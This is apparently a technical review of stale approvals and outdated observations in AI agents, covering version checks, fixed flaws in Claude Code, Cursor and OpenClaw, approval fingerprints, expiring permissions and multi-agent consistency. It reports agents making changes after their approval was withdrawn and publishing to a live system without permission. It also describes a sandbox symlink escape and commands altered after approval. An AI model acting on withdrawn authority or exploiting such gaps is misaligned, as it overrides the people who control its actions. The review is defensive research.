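For a gap of ten seconds, this gives about 0.3% for a record that changes once an hour and 15% for one that changes once a minute. If the agent waits three hours for an approval, even the record that changes once an hour has a 95% chance of having changed. A plain version check therefore suits short gaps and records that rarely change. For longer waits or records that change often, the software can handle a refused write as ATR does. It reads the record again, tests the conditions on the new reading, and resends the write with the new version if they hold. The model needs to replan only if a condition fails.

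If the service accepts conditions, a condition check avoids this extra work, but it is safe only if the list of conditions is complete. A refund may need only a few short tests that a finance department already knows. It is harder to be sure of having listed everything that could make it wrong to delete a file or change a database's structure. The version check is the safer default for rare actions that nobody can undo, because a needless block only makes the agent look again, while a missing condition could lead to lost data. In either case, the software should hold the version number, and the conditions should require that the change has not already happened.

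Neither guard is enough when a condition depends on information held elsewhere. Within one database, the builder can use a transaction or a shared lock. Across systems, the service that makes the change has to verify the outside condition as part of the write. Lyu and colleagues replayed a case in which the refund policy changed just after ATR had tested it. A version check on the order alone allowed the refund in all 100 repetitions, and adding the policy's version to the check blocked it in all 100. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem with permissions. When their software checked permissions with a separate authorisation service and then made the write, no revocation that arrived between the two steps stopped the write.

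## Keeping approvals tied to what was approved

When a person approves a command, script or tool, that approval is the check, and it can go out of date if the agent does hours of other work before acting on it.

Some flaws look like time-of-check to time-of-use gaps but have other causes. An agent may act before anyone has approved anything, or take an action the approval never covered. Checking again for changes fixes neither problem, so a builder has to know which kind of flaw is involved.

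### Disclosed flaws in three products

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) describes the trust-dialog flaw in Claude Code, which let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* describes a related flaw. A project's settings file could direct Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, and Claude Code sent them before it showed the trust prompt. This could expose the user's API key, the secret that gives access to a paid account. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) described both flaws in *Caught in the Hook* after Anthropic had fixed them.

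Rashidi calls the trust-dialog flaw structurally a race, but neither flaw involved a stale approval, because the user had not approved anything. NVD lists the two flaws as code injection and poorly protected credentials, not as races. An agent can prevent both by running nothing from the project, and sending nothing on the project's instructions, until the user has answered the trust dialog.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had a true check-use race of the kind long known in Unix file handling. It was supposed to write files only inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the disk. OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes how an attacker could swap a symbolic link (a name that points to another location) while OpenClaw was writing, so that the file landed outside the sandbox. After the fix, according to the maker's advisory title, reproduced in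 GitLab's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), writes "stay pinned to the sandbox mount root".

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro examined 17 fixed flaws in Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval. In the other twelve, nothing changed after the approval, but the software did something it had never covered. The makers classified four of the first five as TOCTOU flaws, and none of the other twelve. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so these numbers do not show how common each kind is across agents.

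The table combines the three numbered flaws with five from Santos-Grueiro's collection.

| Product | Approval or check | What went wrong | Fix | Check-use race? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536) | Whether the user trusts a project | Project code could run before the answer | Version 1.0.111 | No, the action came first |
| Claude Code (CVE-2026-21852) | Whether the user trusts a project | Requests could go to an attacker before the prompt | Version 2.0.65 | No, the action came first |
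| OpenClaw (CVE-2026-44112) | A write stays inside the sandbox | A link changed during the write | Writes stay pinned to the sandbox | Yes |
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | Somebody rewrote the script | Compares the script with a snapshot taken for the approval | Yes |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The operator tightened the policy | Checks the policy again on delivery | Yes |
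| Cursor | An entry for a tool server | Somebody edited the command in the entry | Asks again when the entry changes | Yes |
| OpenClaw | A command as displayed | The display left out some of its arguments | Displays the full command | No, the approval never covered them |
| Claude Code | A plugin pinned to one version | A branch with the same name supplied different code | Compares the installed version with the pinned one | No, the approval never covered it |

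The fix for the queued action leaves a shorter gap. OpenClaw checks the policy when it delivers the action, but the receiving machine carries it out later.

### Tools that change after approval

The Cursor flaw involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which an agent connects to servers that provide tools. The user approved a configuration entry containing the command that starts such a server. Someone who could edit the project's files could then change that command, and Cursor would run the new one under the old approval. Since version 1.3, Cursor has required new approval whenever the entry changes.

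The same problem can affect a tool's description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. A server can offer a harmless description when the agent first connects and replace it later. Comparing the configuration entry would not reveal this, because the command that starts the server stays the same. The approval therefore has to cover the description and the tool's inputs too, and both have to be checked against the approved versions before use, as Rashidi suggests. This check would still not detect a remote server that changes what a tool does but keeps its description.

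### Approving exact content

An approval can include a fingerprint, a short code computed from the approved content. The software recomputes the fingerprint just before acting. If the content has changed, the two fingerprints won't match, and the software refuses to proceed or asks for a new approval.

*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether agent products make this comparison. An administrator approved a mock transfer of 20 units to a known supplier. A user without the right to approve transfers then changed the pending request to 2,000 units for a different recipient. Two products carried out the changed transfer under the administrator's approval, one of them only when its settings let that user edit the pending request. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, kept a record of the exact call and compared it with the current one when work resumed. It rejected the changed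 call in all six trials and ran the unchanged one in all six.

Kumar recommends that an approval record contain:

- the action, all its arguments and its target
- who requested it, and for which task or session
- who approved it, and under which policy
- when it expires, and whether the agent has already used it
- a fingerprint of the full description that the approver saw.

What the approver sees has to come from the same record that is fingerprinted. If the display shortens the command, the fingerprint may match even though nobody read the command in full. Tying the approval to the call's ID is not enough either, because the arguments attached to that ID can change.

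A fingerprint also protects only what it covers. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) ran Claude Code in a project with a Git hook, a script that runs automatically before changes are saved to the project's history. The user had approved one exact command for saving changes. The agent issued that command unaltered, but in 9 of 20 runs the hook added an edit the user had not meant to include. Wang planted the hook, so this figure does not predict how often this would happen elsewhere. The hook was there from the start, so this was not a check-use race.

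Wang then built a signed approval token that recorded the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. In a replay of 118 recorded runs, the token stopped every use of an approval by a different agent or in a different session. It caught only one in 20 of the hook runs, because every recorded field still matched. It also didn't stop an approved test command from reading a file outside the approval.

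OpenClaw's script fix suggests a partial solution, fingerprinting both the command and the files it will run. This works for a single script but is much harder for a build command that calls dozens of other programs. In that case, the agent's builder has to restrict what the command can access.

### Letting permission expire with the subtask

A fingerprint does not limit how long an approval lasts. A coding agent that needs to edit a file for ten minutes may still have permission to do so hours later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws such permissions when the subtask ends.

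In one example, the agent must add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests. When it also needs a second file, it requests access from PORTICO, which checks the request against rules written for the task and issues a temporary handle. After the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and rejects any attempt to reuse it. The agent cannot extend its access by reporting that it is still working, because PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself launched.

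Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to read a file after its subtask had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test of six forbidden writes, PORTICO allowed none and the other version allowed all of them. These results confirm that withdrawal works as designed, but they do not measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission, because the tests prompted or scripted the reuse.

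Agents were less likely to finish their work with PORTICO, completing 161 of 185 runs of ordinary coding tasks, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. But every PORTICO run stayed within the task's limits, compared with 92% under the fixed list. When agents couldn't request more access, they succeeded in only 21% of runs, so temporary permissions allowed most of the work that a strict starting list had blocked. In another set of tests, agents finished 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task.

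Some of these failures occurred because a permission ended too early and the agent had no trusted way to renew it. Someone also has to write the rules for each task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes. Withdrawing a permission does not erase what the agent has already read. PORTICO also has to check the handle immediately before each action, because otherwise a permission could end between the check and the action.

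### Checking authority as the change takes effect

Expiry at the end of a subtask does not help if the owner withdraws an approval halfway through. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service that makes a change verifies the approval in the same atomic step. It resembles the condition checks used for database writes, but the approval itself is among the conditions. The service makes the change only if:

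- the approval is still in force and covers this exact change
- the facts it depended on still hold
- any work that had to come first has finished
- the request matches what the approval covers
- nobody has cancelled or replaced this line of work.

A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and a manager gives approval 4 for the new version but then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still in force, and approval 4 is for the current version. A service that checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval is for the current version could accept the change, although no approval in force covers version 8.

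Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes without help. Five models carried out tasks under a written rule allowing them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions for it still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which an unprotected agent finished the task by making an unauthorised change.

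| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some of the requests. Notices worked very well for the three strongest models, but they can arrive too late: Qwen often sent the write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. Builders should therefore send notices where possible rather than rely on the model to check the status tool.

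No unauthorised change went through when the check was built into the service, but this follows from the design, since the service and the test applied the same rule. The service also refused no writes in runs where nothing had changed, which is more informative.

In a test with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the agent fixed a bug and prepared to publish the result. The owner then withdrew approval for the live system without telling the agent. With the three strongest models, the agent published anyway in all 12 runs when the service did not check the approval. When the service checked and refused, the agent never published to the live system, and in 11 of the 12 runs it published to a test system for which it had separate approval. The release instructions named the test system as an alternative, so a builder who wants agents to recover from refusals should probably provide one.

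Ordinary measures of success can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro changed three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark so that approval was withdrawn late. Four of the five models made the unauthorised change in every run, and the benchmark's scoring gave them full marks because it checked only the final database.

Some widely used frameworks leave this check to the developer. In October 2026, Santos-Grueiro found that neither LangChain's approval feature nor the OpenHands toolkit reread the approval or the outside state before running an approved call. In tests with LangChain, the owner changed something after the agent had requested a write but before the write ran. All 28 writes still went through, while an added check refused all 28 in matching runs. On average, that check took at most 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler one written for a single service.

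If one service holds the approval and another makes the change, they cannot easily check both in one step. Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, in which the approval service issues a permit for one exact change and the other service uses it up as it makes the change. The permit stays valid even if the owner later withdraws the approval, so it expires quickly. If the limit is too short, though, the permit expires before it can be used. When sixteen workers shared one client program, the typical delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, and almost no permits with a 100-millisecond limit were used in time. When each worker had its own program and its own record to change, at least 95% were used in time.

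### Keeping an approval usable while a person decides

Re-checking prevents a stale approval from taking effect, but it can waste the approver's time. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and an agent asks a manager to approve spending the last one. If another agent spends it while the manager is deciding, the service has to refuse the purchase even though the manager approved it.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) presents MasuGate, which can either re-check the budget after the approval or reserve the money when the agent asks for it. Peng tested both methods with transfers that waited one second for approval while other transfers competed for the same budgets. Re-checking kept spending within the limit, but every waiting approval became useless because a competing transfer spent the money first. Reserving the money preserved every approval. The test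 always included a competing transfer, so re-checking would lose far fewer approvals where conflicts are rare.

Reservations slowed other work when many approvals were pending. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait, compared with 18.0% when MasuGate only re-checked. Reservations also work only for things a service can set aside, such as money, stock or seats. A service cannot reserve a customer's low-risk status, so it has to check that again.

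Peng also ran a scripted purchasing test without language models, comparing MasuGate with two existing products for controlling agents. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed an average of 71.6 purchases per run, of which 12.6 no longer had a valid basis. Omnigent completed 107.6, of which 41.4 were invalid. MasuGate completed 70.6, all of them valid. In this set-up, the two existing products checked team budgets and stock before a purchase took effect, but nothing prevented the budgets or stock from changing between the check and the purchase.

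### How often to ask

All these remedies can lead to more questions for the user. An approval tied to an entire record causes needless blocks, just as a version check does, which happened several times in Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests. An agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models sent two approved writes to the same ticket together, and the first write changed the ticket's version, which invalidated the approval for the second.

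Frequent requests also increase the risk that users will approve them out of habit, as Jones and colleagues described. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval requests. The tests described here used scripted or simulated approvals, so none measured how people respond to frequent requests, and it is unclear how many are too many. Confirmation dialogs are also useless if the agent can press the button itself, as the Android agents did.

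Broad standing approval has clearer risks. Several OpenClaw flaws involved permissions that people had granted for repeated use. Approving one exact command also allowed the same program to run with different arguments, and approving a command in one folder allowed it in another. The fixes narrowed these permissions, which is safer but means users will have to answer more requests.

Asking about every action separately would not solve the problem either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a series of acceptable actions can add up to something the user has forbidden. An agent might have permission to read a customer list and to send email, but not to email the list to an outsider. The paper proposes an approval request that explains what the next action would complete, given what the agent has already done.

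The best compromise is probably to ask for approval more often when an action could do more harm. Payments, deletions and public releases justify a separate approval for the exact content, which the software should check again as the action takes effect. A standing approval is reasonable for reading project files or running tests if it names the folder and the command and expires when the subtask ends. If something changes after approval, the software should first test whether the change affects what the person approved, and ask again only if it does.

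## Keeping observations fresh in long tasks

Besides earlier approvals, an agent on a task lasting hours relies on prices, addresses, file contents and policies that it read near the start. Any of these can change routinely, without an attacker.

### How a reading outlives the fact

*CoAgent* explains that a price an agent has read stays in its context, and the agent treats it as fixed until the software makes the agent reread the price or notifies it of the change.

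In a long task, the agent relies on more observations, and each has more time to become outdated. Suppose an agent relies on twenty independent facts, each changing at random about once a day. The chance that at least one has changed is about 0.2% ten seconds after the agent checks them all and 96% after four hours. Most changes won't affect the next action, but the agent can't tell which ones will without checking again.

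An agent on a long task may also carry its readings into other text, such as a summary written to save space, a plan, or notes for a later session. A summary can keep a price but omit when and on which page the agent read it, which makes the price harder to check. Correcting the original reading doesn't update a plan the agent has already based on it.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 measure different parts of the problem. STALE measures whether a model notices that a fact is out of date. EnvOS and TicToc measure whether it goes back to the source, and STT-Arena and ToolMaze measure whether it changes its plan.

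### Noticing that a stored fact is out of date

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested models on 400 cases in which a later message undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The two messages sit in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments), mostly about other things. Each case has three questions:

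- The first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work.
- The second takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for a bike ridden daily.
- The third asks for a commuting plan and mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over direct updates, such as a new lease in Portland replacing a home in Seattle, and indirect ones, such as the broken leg.

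| System | Direct question | Old fact taken for granted | Action that depends on the change | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
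| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.3% | 0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually said that the old fact no longer held, but it answered most requests that assumed the old fact as if it were still true. This is a serious weakness because users often make requests based on assumptions they haven't checked. The scores date from May 2026, so newer models may do better. Some of the indirect cases are also debatable. In one, the user finds a scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. This is meant to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday.

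Adding a memory system did not reliably help. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems tested, found the newer message in 77.5% of cases for the first two questions, but it ranked the older message first in more than 84%. The problem started when LightMem stored the new message. It retrieved the old entry in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in memory with no marker showing which was current.

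Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMEM, resolves the conflict when new information arrives. It looks for older memories that the new information could affect, then keeps, replaces or retires each one, or marks the current state as unknown. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was much smaller on the third question, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with no memory system.

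### Going back to the source

In STALE, the conversation contains evidence that something has changed. In practice, an agent often has no such evidence, because the change happens in a database and the agent will learn of it only by reading the record again.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated workplace. In one task, the agent reads where a clinic session will take place and starts to book it. The software then moves the session without announcing the change, but the original page stays available and shows the new location. In the other task, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the policy's payment limit changes after the agent has read it. The correct payment is the smaller of the current limit and the claim minus the deductible. The table shows the number of successful runs by what the agent saw just before its final action.

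| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the record | Current value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

Without extra information, Opus 5 caught every change in the insurance task and none in the clinic task. The instructions may explain the difference, since the insurance task referred to the policy in force at approval and the clinic task had no similar wording. Opus 5 reread the policy in all ten of these insurance runs, but Sonnet 5 had the same instructions and reread it in one.

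The reminder was almost useless because the agent followed its link in only one of 16 runs. A builder should therefore show the agent the current value when it decides, instead of telling it to check. The clinic result is strong evidence for this despite the small sample. The insurance results are weaker evidence. Sonnet 5's improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study, and Gemini's was not significant even before the correction.

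Rereading everything wastes time, because some facts hardly ever change. An agent needs to check a share price again after a few minutes, but not the radius of the Earth. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built TicToc to test whether models choose when to reread as people would. It contains 1,864 conversations, each in three versions with a different delay before the user's last question. Annotators judged whether the agent should answer from what it had already read or call a tool again.

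The score averages how often the model called a tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not, so guessing gives 50%. Models scored about 50% without timestamps, and none reached 65% when every message had one. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, while further training on examples showed more promise.

### Knowing the time and using it

A later study, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models often know how much time has passed but do not apply it. The researchers gave five models a conversation in which a user had booked an appointment, such as a medical check-up on 6 May, and saved notes on how to prepare. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. Only the date changes between versions.

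The models (two versions of DeepSeek, two of Qwen, and hy3) reliably called a clock tool when the question gave no date. Many still advised the user to fast and rest for the check-up, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that the date had passed. Putting the current date in the prompt reduced the error. The error disappeared when the software compared the dates and told the model that the appointment date had passed.

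Even with this fix, models that stopped treating the appointment as upcoming often assumed that the user had attended it. Nothing in the conversation supported that assumption. The user might have missed or moved the appointment, so the models should have allowed for this or asked. An agent that discards a stale fact therefore also needs a way to record that the current state is unknown.

### Changing the plan

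*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a change ruins their plan halfway through. Each of the 227 tasks includes an event such as a ticket price rise, an expired hotel booking or a closed warehouse. The developers first ran the original plan to confirm that the event would make it fail. In 30 tasks no solution remains, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user. The table shows the six models with the highest overall success rates.

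| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.2% | 29.9% | 19.8% | 58.9% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.2% | 24.4% | 23.2% | 54.4% | 31.4% |

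Some of these failures have causes other than stale information, because the tasks are hard in other ways. But when Hui and colleagues removed the events, all four models they compared did better, and the models' ranking changed. Failing agents often kept following the old plan, for instance by repeatedly trying a blocked route. Others noticed something was wrong but mistook the cause, or made one successful correction and stopped without checking that the whole task was complete.

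Training can reduce these failures. Hui and colleagues edited example runs so that the agent worked out why a step had failed, read the current state again, and checked the final result. A small model trained on the edited runs solved 25.1% of tasks, averaging 15.3 rounds of tool calls. The same model trained on the unedited runs solved 23.1% and averaged 32.7 rounds. The editing also removed pointless retries, so fresher readings don't explain the whole reduction, but the results show that an agent can re-read the state and still make fewer calls overall.

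ToolMaze tests a related skill, recovering when a tool fails or returns a wrong answer. It has 400 tasks, each run normally and with four kinds of fault (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *When Tools Fail*). Models handled explicit errors fairly easily if the errors were temporary. They had much more trouble with correctly formatted answers with wrong content, such as a negative stock count. When such an answer appeared once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 5.8% of tasks, compared with 77.0% without a fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71.3% to 6.8%, and GLM-5.1 from 75.8% to 8.0%.

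A prompt that warned of faulty tools and explained how to recover raised these rates to 27.8%, 43.3% and 14.8%. Across all four kinds of fault, it raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.2% to 43.6%. A negative stock count is itself a sign of a fault, unlike the page changes that browser agents missed despite a warning. An outdated price usually looks normal, so ToolMaze probably overstates how much a warning helps with stale data.

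Two better-known benchmarks, Gaia2 and τ²-Bench, are partly relevant. In Gaia2, information appears or becomes obsolete as time passes, and Hui and colleagues say it emphasizes how quickly an agent responds. In τ²-Bench, agents follow a company's rules while dealing with simulated users. Hui and colleagues class it as a static environment, while Zheng and colleagues group it with Gaia2 as a test in which another actor or the passage of time can change shared data. Under either description, τ²-Bench is not designed to isolate stale readings.

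### A current fact under an old plan

Updating a fact does not update the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. In *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) give the example of an agent that stores a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels, and the stored requirement changes, but nobody replaces the plan. A second agent retrieves the latest requirement and the latest plan, and ships the order. Checking for outdated memory would not catch the error, because both items are the newest versions. A single agent could make the same mistake if it returned to its own saved plan the next day.

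Their remedy, PlanFence, attaches to each stored plan the identity of the exact records that went into it. Before an important action, it compares three versions of every fact the action depends on:

- the version behind the plan
- the version the agent now holds
- the current version, from the service or agent responsible for that fact.

The action goes ahead only if all three match. In the shipping example, the agent and the source both have the cancellation, but the plan is still based on the earlier requirement. PlanFence therefore requests a new plan and checks again. If there is another mismatch, or if a record is missing, it blocks the action.

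The problem also arose without being staged. In 30 runs with no check, only three of the agents carrying out the plan had an outdated requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on the original requirement. In 15 runs, the agent had the new requirement and still took the wrong action from the old plan. Chen, Wang and Brinton defined this measure after seeing the runs, so they treat it as motivation rather than as a test.

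They then ran 30 workflows with five agents each and changed a requirement after the planning stage. With PlanFence, all 30 ended correctly. A version that refreshed only the requirement acted on the old plan every time, but this comparison favored PlanFence, because the refresh came after the agent had chosen its action. In a fairer variant, the agent received the new requirement before choosing and took the right action in 28 of 30 runs. Another agent, still using the old information, then undid that action, so none of the workflows ended correctly. Refreshing the information for one step is therefore not enough if a later step still uses the old information.

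PlanFence cannot detect a bad plan made from current facts. It also relies on developers to record every relevant input, and it requests a new plan whenever a recorded input changes, even if the change is harmless. ATR avoids this needless replanning by testing whether the reasons for an action still hold, but someone has to write the conditions it tests.

### What freshness costs

Chen, Wang and Brinton also measured the overhead of several approaches over a simulated mobile network. In the test below, facts changed about four times for every important action, and a relevant change always happened between the plan and the action. The delays exclude the time a model needs to replan.

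| Approach | Added delay per action | Data sent per action | Actions from an outdated plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the copy already held | 0 ms | 3.8 KiB | 330 of 330 |
| Re-read the fact but keep the plan | 152 ms | 7.1 KiB | 330 of 330 |
| Announce every change to every agent, then check the plan | 403 ms | 23.5 KiB | 0 of 330 |
| Check the plan's recorded inputs before acting (PlanFence) | 231 ms | 8.1 KiB | 0 of 330 |

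Whether to announce changes or check before acting depends on how often the facts change. Suppose there are *ρ* changes per action and *N* agents, a notice to one agent costs *c*, the action depends on *d* facts, and querying one fact costs *q*. If one round of queries is enough, checking sends less data when

*ρ* > *dq* / ((*N* − 1)*c*).

PlanFence's measured delay stayed between 143 and 237 milliseconds over a 64-fold range of change rates, while the delay from announcing every change grew from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds. Announcing every change was as fast or faster when there was at most about one change per action. PlanFence also lost its advantage when an action depended on nearly all the shared data.

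Notices also take up context, and the model has to judge whether each one matters. In *CoAgent*'s tests, an inexpensive model misjudged a notice's relevance in 5% of trials. The whole system, which also repairs and reorders agents' writes, used 1.15 times as many tokens as running the agents one after another, compared with 1.83 times for restarting an agent's work after every conflict.

Attaching a time to each reading adds the least overhead. The timestamps in TicToc add about twenty characters to a message and require no extra calls. But the results from TicToc and the appointment study suggest that a timestamp alone does little, and that the software should work out what it implies. The software can do this with an expiry date when a fact has a known lifetime, such as a price quote or a login code. An expiry date doesn't help with a cancellation, which can come at any time.

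For most agents, a reasonable rule is for the software to re-read the relevant facts and show the model their current values just before the model decides on an action that could have serious consequences or is hard to undo. The software should do the same when an agent resumes after a long pause or when a step fails for no obvious reason. Facts that rarely change can be re-read less often. If the agent is following a stored plan, the software also has to check that the facts behind the plan still hold. Even after these checks, a write needs its own condition or version check.

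### Recognising staleness in a log

A stale observation, a misreading and a forgotten instruction can all cause the same wrong action. Telling them apart requires knowing the order of events and the exact value the agent received.

| What the log shows | Likely fault |
| --- | --- |
| The agent received a value, the record changed, and the action used the old value | Stale observation |
| The agent received the new value but followed a plan made from the old one | Stale plan |
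| The record did not change, but the action used a different value from the one received | Misreading |
| The values were correct and current, but the action broke a rule the user had set | Forgotten or ignored instruction |
| The record had already changed, but the service returned the old value | Outdated copy at the source |

In the clinic task, for example, booking the session's former location is a staleness failure only if the agent saw that location before the session moved. If the page already showed the new location when the agent read it, the agent misread the page. Re-reading would help with a stale observation and might help with a misreading. It would not fix a forgotten instruction, and if the agent were reading an outdated copy, it would get the same wrong value again.

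Kadu and colleagues log four events separately: the server sending a page, the model receiving it, the record changing, and the agent taking its final action. A server log alone is not enough, because the model may never have received a page the server sent. For stored plans, the log must also identify each record used to make them. In the 30 unchecked workflows, the plans mentioned the requirement in their text but had no link to the version they came from, so software could not have checked them.

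Even a detailed log can lead to the wrong diagnosis. While building EnvOS, Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their own tests, seven of which were present when they scored earlier runs. They also had another AI system, working only from the rules and sample records, produce 39 deliberately corrupted logs. Their checks caught 25 and accepted 12. Before blaming an agent for acting on old information, an investigator should confirm that the change happened at the logged time and that the model received the information recorded in the log.

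## Running several agents on the same data

A version or condition check protects one write at a time, so when several agents share data, the combined result can be wrong even if each write passes its check.

### A repair that missed the copy

*CoAgent* measured such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had left three services running a bad image, the packaged software that Kubernetes uses to start a service. Agent A had to find every affected service and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, one of those services. A canary is a copy that takes a small share of live traffic to test a release, and B had to give it whatever image geo was running.

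| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Near the start | A lists the services and finds three with the bad image |
| 4.5 seconds | B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 seconds | B creates the canary with the bad image |
| 8.2 seconds | A restores the right image on the three services |

Both agents reported success. A's closing check listed the canary, but A judged it outside the incident it had been asked to fix. The canary was not yet running, so nobody would have noticed the bad image until the next release sent live traffic to the canary.

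If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished first, A would have found the canary and repaired it as a fourth faulty service. The canary would have had the right image in either order, so the actual result matches neither.

Database researchers call a set of simultaneous tasks serializable if doing them one at a time, in some order, would have given the same result, with each task reading the same data. The canary case has no such order. B read geo's image before A repaired it, so B must come first, but A listed the services before B created the canary, so A must come first.

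Re-checking geo just before creating the canary would not have helped, because geo had not changed yet. Checking the three services just before A's repairs would not have helped either, because they still had the bad image. A would have found the new canary only by checking the list of services.

### Why separate files are not enough

Some coding systems reduce conflicts by giving each agent its own files to write. Agents A and B already worked this way, since A only changed existing services and B only created a new one. The problem came from what they read, and this approach doesn't restrict reading.

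Other systems give each agent a full copy of the data and merge the copies at the end. Git, the usual tool for this, detects when agents edit the same lines, but the merged program may still fail to compile because one agent relied on code that another had changed. A live cluster or production database usually cannot be copied and merged.

### Why locks and restarts cost so much

Databases have two standard ways to guarantee a serializable result. With locking, each task locks whatever it reads or writes until it finishes, and conflicting tasks wait. Optimistic concurrency control restarts a task if something it read has changed. Waiting and restarting waste little time when a transaction takes milliseconds, but an agent's task can take minutes, most of it spent on model reasoning.

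Agents also read widely. An agent that begins by listing every service on a cluster has to lock all of them or, under optimistic control, restart if any of them changes. Optimistic control also normally keeps changes private until the final check, which is a problem on live systems. An agent repairing a cluster has to apply a change to find out whether it works, so restarting means undoing a change that has already taken effect.

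*CoAgent* ran the canary tasks under several methods, including its own, which sends notices to the agents.

| Method | Time | Right image on the canary? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes | No conflict |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No | B copied the bad image |
| Locking | 53.1 seconds | Yes | The agents blocked each other, and B had to start again |
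| Optimistic control | 63.7 seconds | Yes | B failed the final check and lost about 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Yes | B received a notice and corrected the image |

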